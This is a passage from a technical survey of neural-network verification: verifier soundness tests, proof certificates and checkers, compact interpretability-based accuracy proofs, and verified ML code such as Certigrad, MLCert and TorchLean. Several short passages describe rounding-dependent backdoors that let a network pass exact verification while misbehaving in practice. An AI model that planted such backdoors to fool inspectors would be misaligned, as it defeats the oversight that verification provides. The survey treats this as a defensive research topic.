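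Running networks in coarser arithmetic would also help. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and activations to multiples of fixed steps, so that rounding removes each implementation's small errors and they all give the same result. This is probably better than modelling every graphics processor, but it requires developers to change the network to suit the verifier.

How much this matters depends on who made the network. Developers who verify their own network have little reason to expect a backdoor that depends on rounding, but an inspector verifying a network supplied by a company cannot rule one out so easily.

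### Planted counterexamples

Finding ordinary bugs in a verifier requires giving it properties known to be false and checking whether it reports that they hold. The counterexamples must be hard to find, because most verifiers begin with a quick search for counterexamples and would stop once they found one, before reaching the code that needs testing.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, trained hidden counterexamples into networks. They chose a point near the edge of each permitted region and trained the network to give a wrong answer there while resisting attacks everywhere else in the region. They kept a counterexample only if strong attacks failed to find it, including one with 1,000 random starts and 5,000 steps from each. This produced 26 small networks with 206 hidden counterexamples.

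Three well-known tools wrongly reported that the property holds for some of the 206 instances. The 2023 version of Marabou did so for 29 instances, and α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each did so for 10 when they split on neurons. All 10 involved average pooling, a step that replaces each small window of values with its average. Both tools calculated their bounds with the same library, auto_LiRPA, which treated each window as starting where the previous one ends. When that was not the case, the library gave wrong bounds without warning. Its developers have since fixed the bug. The cause of Marabou's errors is unknown, although its developers suspect a problem in how it works with Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program.

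Comparing verifiers with each other can miss errors that come from a shared library. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT would have returned the same false answer in most of these cases, and the match would have looked like independent confirmation.

Comparing tools also helps little when only one gives an answer. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported that every property in the vision transformer benchmark held. No participant could refute any of them, and the error was discovered only later. ACT's perfect score on the transformers in 2026 may reflect a similar error.

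The competition has since adopted a version of SoundnessBench. According to Kaulen and colleagues, every instance in the 2025 version has a counterexample. The original included an equal number of ordinary instances so that developers could not assume every property was false. The competition's version is a weaker test, because developers who know that every property is false can make sure their tool never reports "holds" on it. Even the original can only reveal bugs that its 26 networks trigger.

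### How the 2026 competition judges counterexamples

Rounding also makes counterexamples harder to judge. In earlier years, the competition's organisers accepted a counterexample even if it missed the specification, as long as the miss was within a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that this changed the problem the tools were solving. A property could hold exactly as written and still have a "counterexample" slightly outside the permitted region, so two tools could give opposite answers and both count as correct.

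For 2026 the organisers required the input to lie exactly within the permitted region. They ran the network on that input themselves, using a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, and ignored any output the tool had reported.

Suppose the property is that the output stays below 5. If the organisers' run gives 5.00001, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that reported "holds" loses 150 points. If the run gives 4.99995, the counterexample misses by less than the tolerance of 0.0001, so the tool that found it gets full points, but tools that reported "holds" lose none. If the run gives 4.99, the tool that submitted the counterexample loses 150 points.

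The competition can therefore still reward two opposite answers, but only in borderline cases and only because of the output. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the rule does not settle these cases. The organisers' own run also rounds, so a counterexample very close to the limit could pass with one version of the software and fail with another. Fixing the version makes the verdict repeatable, but the verdict still depends on the implementation, and such close cases may have no implementation-independent answer.

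### A certificate for a two-neuron network

Tests can show that a verifier has bugs, but not that a particular answer is right. To show that, the verifier can output a certificate with each answer.

The two-neuron network from the previous section shows how this works. Its inputs x1 and x2 lie between 0 and 1, and its output is y = 2·v2 − v1. An example in Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, asks whether y can be between 4 and 5. (Verifiers usually describe the bad outcome and look for an input that causes it, so "no" is the reassuring answer.) If z1 and z2 stand for the two neurons' sums before ReLU, the linear part of the network is

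```
2·x1 + x2 − z1 = 0
x2 − x1 − z2   = 0
2·v2 − v1 − y  = 0
```

Simple interval bounds put v1 between 0 and 3 and v2 between 0 and 1, and the query restricts y to between 4 and 5. The left side of the last equation is largest when v2 = 1, v1 = 0 and y = 4, where it equals 2·1 − 0 − 4 = −2. So the left side can never be 0, and no input produces an output between 4 and 5.

The whole certificate is the vector (0, 0, 1). Its entries multiply the three equations, so only the last one remains. Other vectors can combine many equations. The checker calculates the largest value that the combined left side can take within the bounds. If this value is negative, the equations and bounds contradict each other.

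The Farkas lemma, a classic theorem about linear equations and inequalities, guarantees that such a vector exists whenever there is a contradiction. Let A be the table of coefficients, x the list of all variables, and l and u their lower and upper bounds. Exactly one of these two statements is true:

> There is an x with l ≤ x ≤ u and A·x = 0.
>
> There is a w such that wᵀ·A·x < 0 for every x with l ≤ x ≤ u.

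The two statements cannot both be true, since A·x = 0 would make wᵀ·A·x equal to 0 as well. A checker relies only on this half of the lemma. The harder half, that at least one of the statements is true, ensures that a verifier can always find a certificate when a linear problem has no solution.

The check does not depend on how the verifier found w. If rounding errors or bugs have produced a bad vector, the largest value will not be negative and the checker will reject the certificate, even if the verifier's answer is true. A bad vector cannot make the checker accept a false answer.

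### Case splits turn the certificate into a tree

Now suppose the query is whether y can be between 1.2 and 2. It cannot, because y is at most 1, but the three equations and their bounds don't prove this. They allow x1, x2, z1, z2 and v1 to be 0 while v2 is 1 and y is 2. The network can't produce these values, because v2 must equal ReLU(z2), which is 0 here. But since they satisfy the equations and bounds, the Farkas lemma implies that no vector can serve as a certificate.

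The verifier can split on the neuron v2, and the certificate then needs a vector for each case:

- If the neuron is off, v2 is 0. The left side of the last equation is at most 0 − 0 − 1.2 = −1.2, so (0, 0, 1) works again.
- If the neuron is on, v2 = z2. The neuron v1 is always on because z1 is never negative, so v1 = z1 too. Adding v1 − z1 = 0 and v2 − z2 = 0 to the list makes five equations, and the vector (−1, 2, 1, 1, −2) combines them into x2 − 4·x1 − y = 0. The left side is at most 1 − 0 − 1.2 = −0.2.

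The certificate is now a tree, with a split at the root and a vector at each of its two leaves. Harder properties need more splits and therefore larger trees. The checker confirms that every split covers both states of a neuron and that every leaf contains a valid vector.

The checker also has to check steps such as "z1 is never negative, so v1 = z1", which depend on ReLU and do not follow from the linear equations. The certificate records each such step as a lemma, with the rule that justifies the step and a vector that proves the bound the step starts from.

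### Certificates from Marabou

In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added certificates of this kind to Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. Marabou uses the simplex method, which works by adding multiples of equations to one another. The researchers made it record the multipliers, so the vector is ready as soon as a contradiction appears. Their version stores one vector for each variable's current upper bound and one for its lower bound, and updates them as the bounds improve. Saving a proof of every step would take too much memory, because a run can tighten its bounds many thousands of times.

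In a test on the 45 ACAS Xu networks with four properties each, Marabou reported that there was no counterexample for 113 of the 180 queries. Producing the certificates made it only 5.7% slower on average, and checking them took less time than solving the queries.

The certificates had more than 1.46 million leaves, and the checker rejected 77 of them. Even one rejected leaf leaves a gap in the proof, and only 97 of the 113 queries had no rejected leaves. Isac and colleagues passed the 77 rejected cases to cvc5, a general-purpose solver with more reliable arithmetic, which confirmed each one in under 20 seconds. Marabou's answers were therefore right, although some steps in its proofs were wrong. This suggests using a fast verifier for most cases and a slower, more exact solver for the few that are numerically difficult.

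The certificates did not cover Marabou's simplification of each problem, which happens before it starts recording the proof, so an error at that stage could go unnoticed. The researchers also switched off some of Marabou's methods for tightening bounds because those methods could not yet produce certificates.

### A checker with exact arithmetic

Marabou's original checker is a C++ program that itself uses floating-point arithmetic. It is much simpler than Marabou, but nobody had proved it correct. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that the reliability of the verifier then depends on that of the checker.

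Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, began to rewrite the checker in Imandra, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. Theorems proved about the checker therefore apply to the program that runs, not to a separate description of it. Imandra's arithmetic has unlimited precision, so the checker does not round. The 2023 version was about 150 times slower than the C++ checker on ACAS Xu certificates, though it checked each one in less than 40 minutes.

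Desmartin and colleagues proved the most important steps of the 2024 version correct. They proved the half of the Farkas lemma that a checker needs, and showed that a leaf which passes the check has no solution. They also proved that splitting a ReLU into "on" and "off" covers every possibility, and that each of the eight ReLU rules Marabou uses for its lemmas is valid.

Desmartin and colleagues have not yet combined these results into a proof that the whole program is sound, which they leave for future work. A mistake in how the program passes bounds from one part of the tree to another, for instance, could still make it accept a bad certificate. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) calls the program "the first certified proof checker for neural network verification", which is fair only if "certified" refers to the core of the checker.

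Desmartin and colleagues tested the checker on 90 queries about a small robot that has to find its way without a map. It accepted all the certificates, as did the C++ checker. But it took about 106 seconds on average, about 2,000 times as long as the C++ checker's 0.05 seconds and over a hundred times longer than Marabou had needed to solve the queries. They attribute much of the difference to data structures chosen to make the proofs easier, and they expect that faster ones would help.

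### Certificates for α,β-CROWN and similar tools

Marabou is no longer among the fastest verifiers, and the leading tools do most of their work without the simplex method. Their calculations can still yield the same kind of certificate. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) observes that modern verifiers already calculate linear bounds, and proposes exporting the multipliers behind those bounds as exact fractions. Any verifier could use this format, and its results could be checked without trusting the verifier.

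The two-neuron network shows why this is possible. The linear relaxation in the previous section bounds v2 by the line (z2 + 1)/2 and rules out an output between 1.2 and 2 without a split. The certificate would consist of this line and the multipliers that combine it with the equations. A checker would also have to confirm that the line never falls below ReLU for z2 between −1 and 1, but checking the two ends is enough because ReLU is convex.

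*TorchLean* (2026), described in a later section, takes a similar approach, using Lean to check bounds from an external CROWN-type verifier.

The main obstacle is proof size. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), the tool can process tens of thousands of subregions at once on a graphics processor. A complete certificate needs evidence for every subregion the tool closes, and an exact-arithmetic checker has to go through all of that evidence. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the number of splits, and with it the size of the proof, can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

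Better engineering is unlikely to remove this problem entirely. Isac and colleagues point out that if every true property of a ReLU network had a short certificate, NP would equal coNP. Whether they are equal is a major open question in complexity theory, but most researchers expect that they differ, in which case some true properties have only very long certificates. The properties people care about may be easier to certify than the worst case, just as they are often easier to verify.

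Many certificates are longer than necessary. For the query about outputs between 4 and 5, the tree that Desmartin and colleagues print splits on a neuron, although one vector at the root would have been enough. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) is about making such certificates smaller.

Certificates may also make verifiers faster. If a vector shows that a contradiction depends on the states of only three neurons, the verifier can skip every other case in which those three neurons have the same states. *PICID* (2025) applies this idea, known as clause learning, using the proofs that the verifier produces during its search. NeuralSAT already uses clause learning, and *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023), which introduced NeuralSAT, suggests that the tool could produce certificates with little extra work. If certificates save more time than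 they take to produce, developers will have a stronger reason to support them than wanting their results to be checked.

### What an accepted certificate still assumes

Even a fully verified checker would only establish that certain equations, bounds and ReLU conditions have no common solution. The Imandra checker receives these from Marabou and does not read the original network file. If Marabou misread a weight or left out a layer, the certificate could be valid but apply to a different network. Someone therefore has to confirm that the equations match the file and that the file is the one in use.

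The certificate also applies only to exact arithmetic. The backdoored digit classifier of Szász and colleagues behaves normally when 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 1, as it does in exact arithmetic. An exact checker could rightly accept a certificate that this network is robust around a particular image, even though the network gets almost every image wrong in 32-bit arithmetic.

Checking a certificate also does not show whether the query was worth asking. The vector (0, 0, 1) proves that the two-neuron network never gives an output between 4 and 5. If any output above 0.5 were dangerous, the certificate would still be valid, even though the network outputs 1 when x1 is 0 and x2 is 1.

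## Proving how accurate a small transformer is

Most of the theorems about image classifiers in the previous two sections, including those about the competition's vision transformers, cover small changes to one input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) instead covers all possible inputs to a transformer. Its theorems give a lower bound on accuracy, the share of those inputs that the network answers correctly.

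The task is to return the largest of k numbers. In the main experiment, k is 4 and each number is a whole number from 0 to 63, so there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The networks are about as simple as a transformer can be, with one layer, one attention head and none of the neurons that usually follow attention. The researchers trained 151 of them from different random starting points, each on less than 2.5% of the possible inputs. On average, the networks were right 99.92% of the time.

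Each proof has two parts. The first is a program C that reads a network's weights and outputs a number, together with a pen-and-paper proof that this number is never higher than the network's accuracy:

> For every network M of this design, C(M) ≤ accuracy(M).

The second part is a run of C on one particular network. If C outputs 0.95, the network answers at least 95% of all inputs correctly.

The simplest choice of C runs the network on every input and counts the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy but takes a long time. Gross and colleagues looked for compact proofs, which need much less computation. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in running C, because the run is much longer than the general argument.

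### How the network finds the largest number

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out a network's method from its weights. These networks use a simple method in which the attention head gives each of the four numbers an attention weight, and raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4. The head then copies the numbers into the output in proportion to their attention weights, so the largest usually dominates. If the input is 20, 50, 7, 31, the 50 has roughly ten billion times the attention weight of the 31. If the two largest numbers are 50 and 49, the ratio is only 3.4.

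This structure makes it unnecessary to check every input. It is enough to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Take 20, 50, 7, 31 again, and some wrong answer r. Each position adds a certain amount to r's lead over 50 or subtracts from it, and 50 beats r if the total is negative. With the 50 and the 31 fixed, the total is highest when both other positions hold whichever of 20 and 7 helps r more. So if the network answers 50 for both 20, 50, 20, 31 and 7, 50, 7, 31, it must also answer 50 for 20, 50, 7, 31. (The order of the numbers has a small effect too, and the proof assumes the least favourable order.)

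The number of cases now grows with the cube of v, the number of different values, regardless of input length, which matters most for long inputs. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 networks, some of them to find the largest of 20 numbers. Running one of these 20-number networks on every input would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, or about 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The shorter proof took less than two minutes and established an average accuracy of at least 88.4%. For 5 and 10 numbers, the corresponding lower bounds were 94.1% and 91.4%.

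Proofs that are shorter still can't consider three numbers at a time. They assume the worst about all numbers well below the largest, and they count an input as wrong if its two largest different numbers are too close together. They must also bound sums without looking at all the variables at once, which can make the bounds very loose. Suppose one quantity is 10·y and another is z − 10·y, where y is 0 or 1 and z lies between −0.1 and 0.1. Their sum is z, so it is never below −0.1. But the separate minimums are 0 and −10.1, which add up to −10.1, because the first assumes that y is 0 and the second that y is 1. Moving the second quantity's average for each y, which is −10·y, to the first quantity fixes this. The separate minimums are then 0 and −0.1, which add up to the true minimum. This trick alone raised the average accuracy that one strategy could prove from 34.9% to 70.2%.

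### Short proofs and tight bounds

Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies on each of the 151 networks. The table shows six of these strategies, with d standing for the length of each network's internal vectors (32). "Unexplained dimensions" is the paper's measure of how much the explanation leaves open, roughly the number of values that the proof has to look up because the explanation does not predict them.

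| What the proof goes through | Cost grows with | Operations | Accuracy proved (average) | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every input | vᵏ⁺¹·k·d | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Inputs with up to three different numbers | v³·k² | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Pairs of numbers | v²·k² + v²·d | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Pairs, without the averaging trick | v²·k² + v²·d | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |
| Pairs, with attention simplified | v²·k² + v·d² + v²·d | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |
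| Pairs, with attention simplified more cheaply | v²·k² + v·d + v²·d | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2¹² |

The first shortcut cuts the work by a factor of about four million and lowers the provable accuracy by less than five percentage points. The next cuts the work by a further factor of 16 but lowers the provable accuracy by another 25 points. After that, the proofs hardly get any shorter. The term v²·d comes from the copying step, which the researchers could not shorten. They suspect this is because they do not understand how the network copies 64 different numbers through vectors with only 32 entries.

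### Does better understanding give shorter proofs?

Gross and colleagues argue that it does, because proofs with fewer unexplained dimensions tend to need fewer operations. This correlation is partly built in, since looking up a value takes at least one operation and a proof that has to look up a billion values therefore cannot be short. The pattern also does not hold among the shortest proofs, where simplifying the attention halves the unexplained dimensions but roughly doubles the number of operations.

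Another comparison keeps the length of the proof fixed. The same proof tends to give a tighter bound for networks that more closely follow the rule "larger numbers get more attention". In the family of proofs with the clearest trend, how closely a network follows the rule accounts for about 41% of the variation in tightness. This supports a link between faithful explanations and tight bounds, but not between understanding and proof length.

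*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) provides a better test because it compares rival explanations of the same networks. Each network receives two rearrangements of five objects, out of 120 possible, and has to output the result of doing one after the other. Earlier researchers had proposed two explanations of how such networks work, and Wu and colleagues proposed a third that combines them.

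The researchers turn an explanation into a proof by building an idealised network that follows it exactly. They calculate the margin by which the idealised network scores the right answer above any other, and the most that the real network's scores can deviate from it. The real network is certainly right wherever the margin exceeds this deviation. Under the new explanation, the idealised network is so symmetrical that a single run establishes the margin for all 14,400 inputs.

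Proofs based on the new explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks, in about 0.75 seconds each, compared with 2.2 seconds to run every input. A similar proof based on one of the earlier explanations gave a lower bound of 0% for every network. The proofs based on the new explanation also gave 0% for roughly half of the networks. On inspection, many of these networks turned out to work differently from how the explanation describes, so the failed proofs had exposed gaps in the researchers' understanding.

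This is good evidence that a short, tight proof requires a good explanation. It is less certain that a good explanation will yield such a proof. Wu and colleagues concede that the earlier explanation makes correct observations and that their translation of it may have been needlessly pessimistic. They also wrote the proofs for both explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to assess how accurate and simple an explanation is, but they seem more reliable for confirming good explanations than for rejecting bad ones.

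Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, extended the method to a layer of ReLU neurons, which the first networks lacked. Their network adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by 59. They found that the layer's 512 neurons approximate an integral, with each neuron supplying the area of one rectangle under a curve. The layer's error is therefore at most the gap between the rectangles and the curve. Calculating this bound takes time proportional to the number of neurons plus 59, whereas checking every input means running all 59² pairs through the layer. The result does not bound the accuracy of the whole network.

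### Small errors that add up

No explanation matches a trained network exactly, so a proof has to include a worst-case bound on the difference. The sum of 100 errors of size 0.01 with random signs is typically about 0.1, but without information about the signs, the proof has to allow for a total of 1. This gap can widen with each matrix or layer the errors pass through.

Gross and colleagues ran into this problem even with a single layer. The table of numbers that determines attention has one dominant pattern, about 620 times stronger than the next, so replacing the table with that pattern changes little. But the table is a product of several matrices. When the researchers simplified each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst way, the calculated error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the accuracy bound was useless. They suspect there is often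 no short explanation for why such errors cancel in practice.

Random testing avoids this problem because it uses the real network. Networks trained to find the largest of 20 numbers are right about 99.5% of the time. Testing one on 10,000 random inputs would establish its accuracy to within about 0.15 percentage points, with 95% confidence, whereas the proof guarantees only that accuracy is at least 88.4%. Tests are poor at finding rare failures, but a bound of 88.4% does not rule them out either. Unlike testing, the proof identifies groups of inputs on which the network is certainly right, so it still gives a bound if some inputs turn out to be more common than others.

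The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work, considers provable guarantees for large networks unworkable in the long run, according to its post *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. It hopes to replace proofs with estimates that use a network's structure without assuming the worst case. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports a method for estimating the average output of networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. In some cases the method matches the accuracy of random sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation, and its advantage is even greater for rare events. But these networks have random weights, and trained networks are likely to be much harder to estimate.

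### Larger networks

Researchers have had to write each compact proof by hand, for one task and one type of network. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) proposes a way to automate this. A crosscoder is an auxiliary network that describes the activity in many layers of a model using one shared list of features. The proof follows these features through the model and adds up the errors:

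> error after layer l ≤ K × (error after layer l − 1) + new error in layer l

K is the most a layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. If K were 3 in each of ten layers, an error at the start could grow 59,049-fold. For a 33-million-parameter language model that writes children's stories, the method gave useful bounds for single layers of neurons but not for the whole model.

Part of the new error comes from several features acting on the same neuron. Training the crosscoder to avoid this raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 80%, but made the crosscoder's description of the model about 20% less accurate. The higher share should make later proofs tighter, although it has not yet produced a bound for a whole model.

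Explanations of larger models may also be too inaccurate to support a proof. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* examines simpler networks that researchers use as stand-ins for parts of GPT-2, and proves limits on how far each can deviate from the real layer when words in a sentence are replaced with synonyms. The limits are much looser in later layers. Attacks also found larger deviations there, so the looseness comes only partly from the calculations. Retraining one stand-in reduced its limit by about 90%, but even then only two or three of its 20 most active features were guaranteed to stay in the top 20.

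*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) instead changes the model to make it easier to verify. It removes normalisation from a model the size of GPT-2, replaces some attention heads with ordinary programs, and verifies a claim about the small part that closes quotation marks. The claim covers a list of 1,280 prompts. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), accuracy proofs that build on explanations still work only for small models.

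An accuracy theorem for a chatbot would also need a probability for each input and a rule for scoring answers, and nobody has such a rule for harm or deception. When the task is to find the largest of four numbers, all inputs are equally likely and the scoring rule is a formula.

### Pen-and-paper proofs and proofs checked by a kernel

Gross and colleagues call their results formal proofs, but these are not machine-checked in the sense of the first section. The paper presents the general theorem as ordinary mathematics for human readers, and an ordinary program calculates the bound for each network. A reader has to trust the written argument, the program and the software it runs on. The theorem also concerns exact arithmetic, whereas the program rounds, and the researchers leave this gap to future work.

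To close these gaps, somebody would have to state and prove the general theorem in a proof assistant, bound the rounding errors, and evaluate C on the actual weights with the kernel or a verified program. For inputs with up to three different numbers, evaluating C takes about 34 million operations per network, which seems feasible for a verified program.

*Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) uses Lean to check general theorems that bound how errors spread through the layers of a compressed transformer. But the paper measures how much each layer magnifies its input only on particular runs, and it states that these measurements are not worst-case limits. Lean can confirm that the bounds follow from the assumptions, but not that the measured values would hold for other inputs.

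AI systems can now do much of the mathematical work. In *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026), an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol derived several theorems about what one-layer, attention-only transformers can compute in about 9.5 hours of work. The researchers set the problem and the criteria for success, started a separate search for one counterexample, and tidied up the AI-written Lean proofs. The theorems concern what such networks could compute with suitable weights, so they don't establish how accurate a trained one is. An agent with these abilities could probably write the general part of a compact proof for a new task, but the leftover errors in the network's weights would be just as large.

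## Machine-learning code with proofs: TorchLean and its predecessors

The accuracy bounds in the previous section apply to one set of weights and must be recalculated after any further training. Theorems about the code that trains and runs networks hold for any weights. Researchers have been checking such theorems by machine since 2017, but they differ greatly in how much they imply about the trained model.

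### Procedures that provably stop

The perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt invented in 1957, is a single artificial neuron that sorts points into two classes. It calculates w·x + b, where x is the list of numbers that describes a point, and outputs +1 or −1 depending on the sign. The training algorithm goes through the examples repeatedly until it completes a pass without mistakes. Whenever the neuron misclassifies a point x with label l, the algorithm adds l·x to w and l to b.

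Murphy, Gray and Stewart (2017), in *Verified Perceptron Convergence Theorem*, wrote this algorithm in Rocq (then called Coq) and proved two facts about it, for every list of examples and all starting weights:

If some choice of w and b separates the two classes, the program stops after finitely many passes. Whenever it stops, its weights classify every training example correctly.

The second fact holds because the program stops only when it makes no mistakes. The first follows from two bounds on the squared distance between the current and starting weights. After k updates, this squared distance is at least A·k² and at most C·k, where A and C are positive constants that depend on the examples and the starting weights. Both bounds can hold only while k is at most C/A, because k² grows faster than k. *Verifying Numerical Methods with Isabelle/HOL* (2025) contains a machine-checked version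 with an explicit limit of (R/γ)² updates, where R is an upper bound on the size of the examples and γ measures how far they stay from the boundary between the classes. If R is 10 and γ is 0.5, training needs at most 400 updates.

The program calculates with exact fractions, so rounding cannot invalidate the theorem. But the theorem applies to only one neuron, does not cover points outside the training set, and does not guarantee that the program stops if the classes overlap. Murphy and colleagues also tried the less demanding arrangement from the first section, in which an ordinary C++ program found the weights and a verified program checked them.

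Cipollina, Karatarakis and Wiedijk (2025), in *Formalized Hopfield Networks and Boltzmann Machines*, proved a similar theorem in Lean about running a network. A Hopfield network stores patterns and recalls them from damaged copies. Each neuron is +1 or −1, every connection has the same weight in both directions, and the neurons update one at a time. The proof assigns an energy to each state. Whenever a neuron changes, either the energy falls, or it stays the same and the neuron goes from −1 to +1, so the network can never return to a state it has left. With n neurons there are only 2ⁿ states, so the network eventually settles. If the neurons update in a fixed, repeating order, it settles within n·2ⁿ updates, or 10,240 for ten neurons.

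The formal proof showed that every neuron must keep being updated, a condition that textbooks often omit. If the schedule permanently skips a neuron that needs to change, the network never becomes stable. Even then, the theorem guarantees only that the network settles, not that it settles on the pattern the user wanted. Cipollina and colleagues also analysed the Hebbian rule, a simple way to choose the weights W. If the m stored patterns are orthogonal, meaning uncorrelated, then W·p = (n − m)·p for each pattern p, which makes p stable when m is less than n. Correlation between patterns adds a term to this equation that can make them unstable.

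### Certigrad and correct gradients

Most networks learn by gradient descent. The loss measures the network's error, and the gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. Training uses the gradient to move the weights in the direction that reduces the loss. Backpropagation is the standard way to calculate the gradient. Bugs in backpropagation code are hard to notice because a network with slightly wrong gradients may still learn, but less well, and developers tend to blame the data or the design.

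Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017), in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, show with a small example how a proof can find such a bug. The function softplus is log(1 + eˣ), and a programmer has written its derivative as 1/(1 + eˣ). Lean applies the rules of calculus and is left with this equation to prove:

> 1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ)

The right side is the correct derivative. The two sides agree only at x = 0, so a test at 0 would have passed, but the proof fails and shows the formula the programmer should have used.

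Selsam and colleagues used this approach to build Certigrad, a system for training networks that may include random steps. Their main theorem is

> E[backprop(g, θ, X)] = ∇θ E[cost(g, X)]

where g is the network, θ its weights, X the values that arise in a random run, and E the average over such runs. A single run can give a gradient that is too high or too low, but the average is exactly right.

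The theorem assumes that the network is well formed, that the averages and the necessary derivatives exist, and that the order of differentiating and averaging can validly be swapped. The researchers missed some of these preconditions at first and found them by attempting the proof. The proof also exposed two errors in a faster version of the program. For particular networks, a separate Lean program tries to prove the preconditions automatically.

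To save time, the researchers assumed standard facts of calculus as axioms, which is risky. In their example, if x/x = 1 is assumed without requiring x to be nonzero, Lean can prove that 0 = 0·(0/0) = 0/0 = 1, and from that any statement. Their first axioms left out some conditions, and they later corrected the axioms without having to change the program.

Selsam and colleagues tested Certigrad on a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images, using the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. The loss fell at the same rate as in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, and each pass through the data took 7% longer on two processor cores. This speed came from Eigen, an unverified library that did the matrix arithmetic. The theorem also assumes exact real numbers, so it does not cover the program's rounding errors.

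### MLCert and accuracy on new data

MLCert, a system from 2019, comes with a theorem about what a network has learned. The theorem, which Rocq has checked, holds whatever program did the training:

> Pr[accuracy on new data + ε < accuracy on training data] ≤ N·e^(−2ε²m)

Here m is the number of training examples and N is the number of different networks the weights can encode. A network chosen in advance is very unlikely to do much better on m random examples than it does in general. But training picks one network out of N because it does well on those examples, so the bound on the probability of such a gap has to be N times as large.

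MLCert's developers applied the theorem to a digit classifier with 784 inputs, ten hidden neurons and ten outputs, which they trained on 240,000 images. With 2-bit weights, the network takes up 15,944 bits, so N is 2¹⁵⁹⁴⁴. For a failure probability of one in a billion, ε is 0.152. The network classified 92.5% of the training images correctly, so the guaranteed accuracy is about 77%. A version with 16-bit weights was more accurate, at 95.8%, but N is so much larger that the guaranteed accuracy falls to 53%.

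Testing on images that played no part in training removes N from the formula. With 40,000 such images, the guarantees rise to 91% and 94%, so for these networks ordinary testing gives a much better bound than the training-data theorem. The training-data bound would be even less useful for large models, since a network with a billion 16-bit weights would need about 550 billion independent training examples to bring ε down to 0.1.

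Both guarantees assume that new data come from the same source as the old. They fail if someone has poisoned the training data or if conditions change after deployment. The formula also uses accuracies that unverified scripts measured.

### The exported file and the running program

TorchLean is a Lean library for building, training and verifying neural networks, with an interface modelled on PyTorch. Its main purpose is to ensure that the network being verified is the same one that was built and trained.

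Developers usually train a PyTorch program, export it to a file in a standard format such as ONNX, and give the file to a network verifier. Any resulting theorem is about the file, which may behave differently from the program. One common way to export a program is to run it on a sample input and record the operations. If the program brightens dark images before classifying them and the sample is a bright image, the recording leaves out the brightening step, and a robustness proof for the file does not apply to what the program does with dark images. *TorchLean* notes that the meaning of an exported file can also depend on the version of the format and on the software that reads it.

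TorchLean translates a network into a computation graph, a list of operations in which each one uses only earlier results. It uses the same graph to run the network, calculate gradients and prove bounds. But a proof can still be about the wrong network if the network comes from elsewhere. To test TorchLean on instances in the format of the annual verification competition, its developers converted the ONNX files with a Python script, which could introduce such a mistake.

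Even for networks written in TorchLean, the proof that the graph matches the program covers only a simple class of programs without gradients. For other programs, a weaker theorem shows that each completed run corresponds to some graph with the same values and gradients.

### One neuron in TorchLean

The paper's smallest training example has two inputs and one neuron. Its graph is

```
v1 = W·x
v2 = v1 + b
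y  = ReLU(v2)
```

The first check is on the shapes of tensors, and it happens before the program runs. W, x and b are tensors, which are tables of numbers with any number of dimensions, and TorchLean makes a tensor's shape part of its type. A tensor of shape n × s is a function that returns a tensor of shape s for each position from 0 to n − 1. If somebody connects this neuron to a layer with three outputs, Lean rejects the program, whereas PyTorch would report an error only when it ran that line.

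Suppose W = (1, −1), b = 0.5, and the first training example is x = (1, 0) with a target of 2. Running the graph gives v1 = 1, v2 = 1.5 and y = 1.5. The loss is (1.5 − 2)² = 0.25.

Backpropagation works through the graph in reverse. The loss changes at a rate of 2·(1.5 − 2) = −1 as y increases. The neuron is on, so the rate is also −1 for v2 and b. The first weight multiplies an input of 1 and the second an input of 0, so their rates are −1 and 0. One training step of size 0.2 changes W to (1.2, −1) and b to 0.7. The output becomes 1.9 and the loss falls to 0.01.

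The same graph also works with intervals. If both inputs can be anything from 0 to 1, then v1 lies between −1 and 1.2, v2 between −0.3 and 1.9, and y between 0 and 1.9.

TorchLean's theorem about backpropagation applies to graphs of any size:

> backprop(G, x, s) = (D⟦G⟧(x))ᵀ·s

⟦G⟧ is the function that the graph G computes, and D⟦G⟧(x) is the table of its derivatives at x. The list s gives each output a weight. If the loss is the only output, setting s to 1 gives the ordinary gradient. When several later operations use the same value, backpropagation must add their contributions, and the proof shows that this sum is correct.

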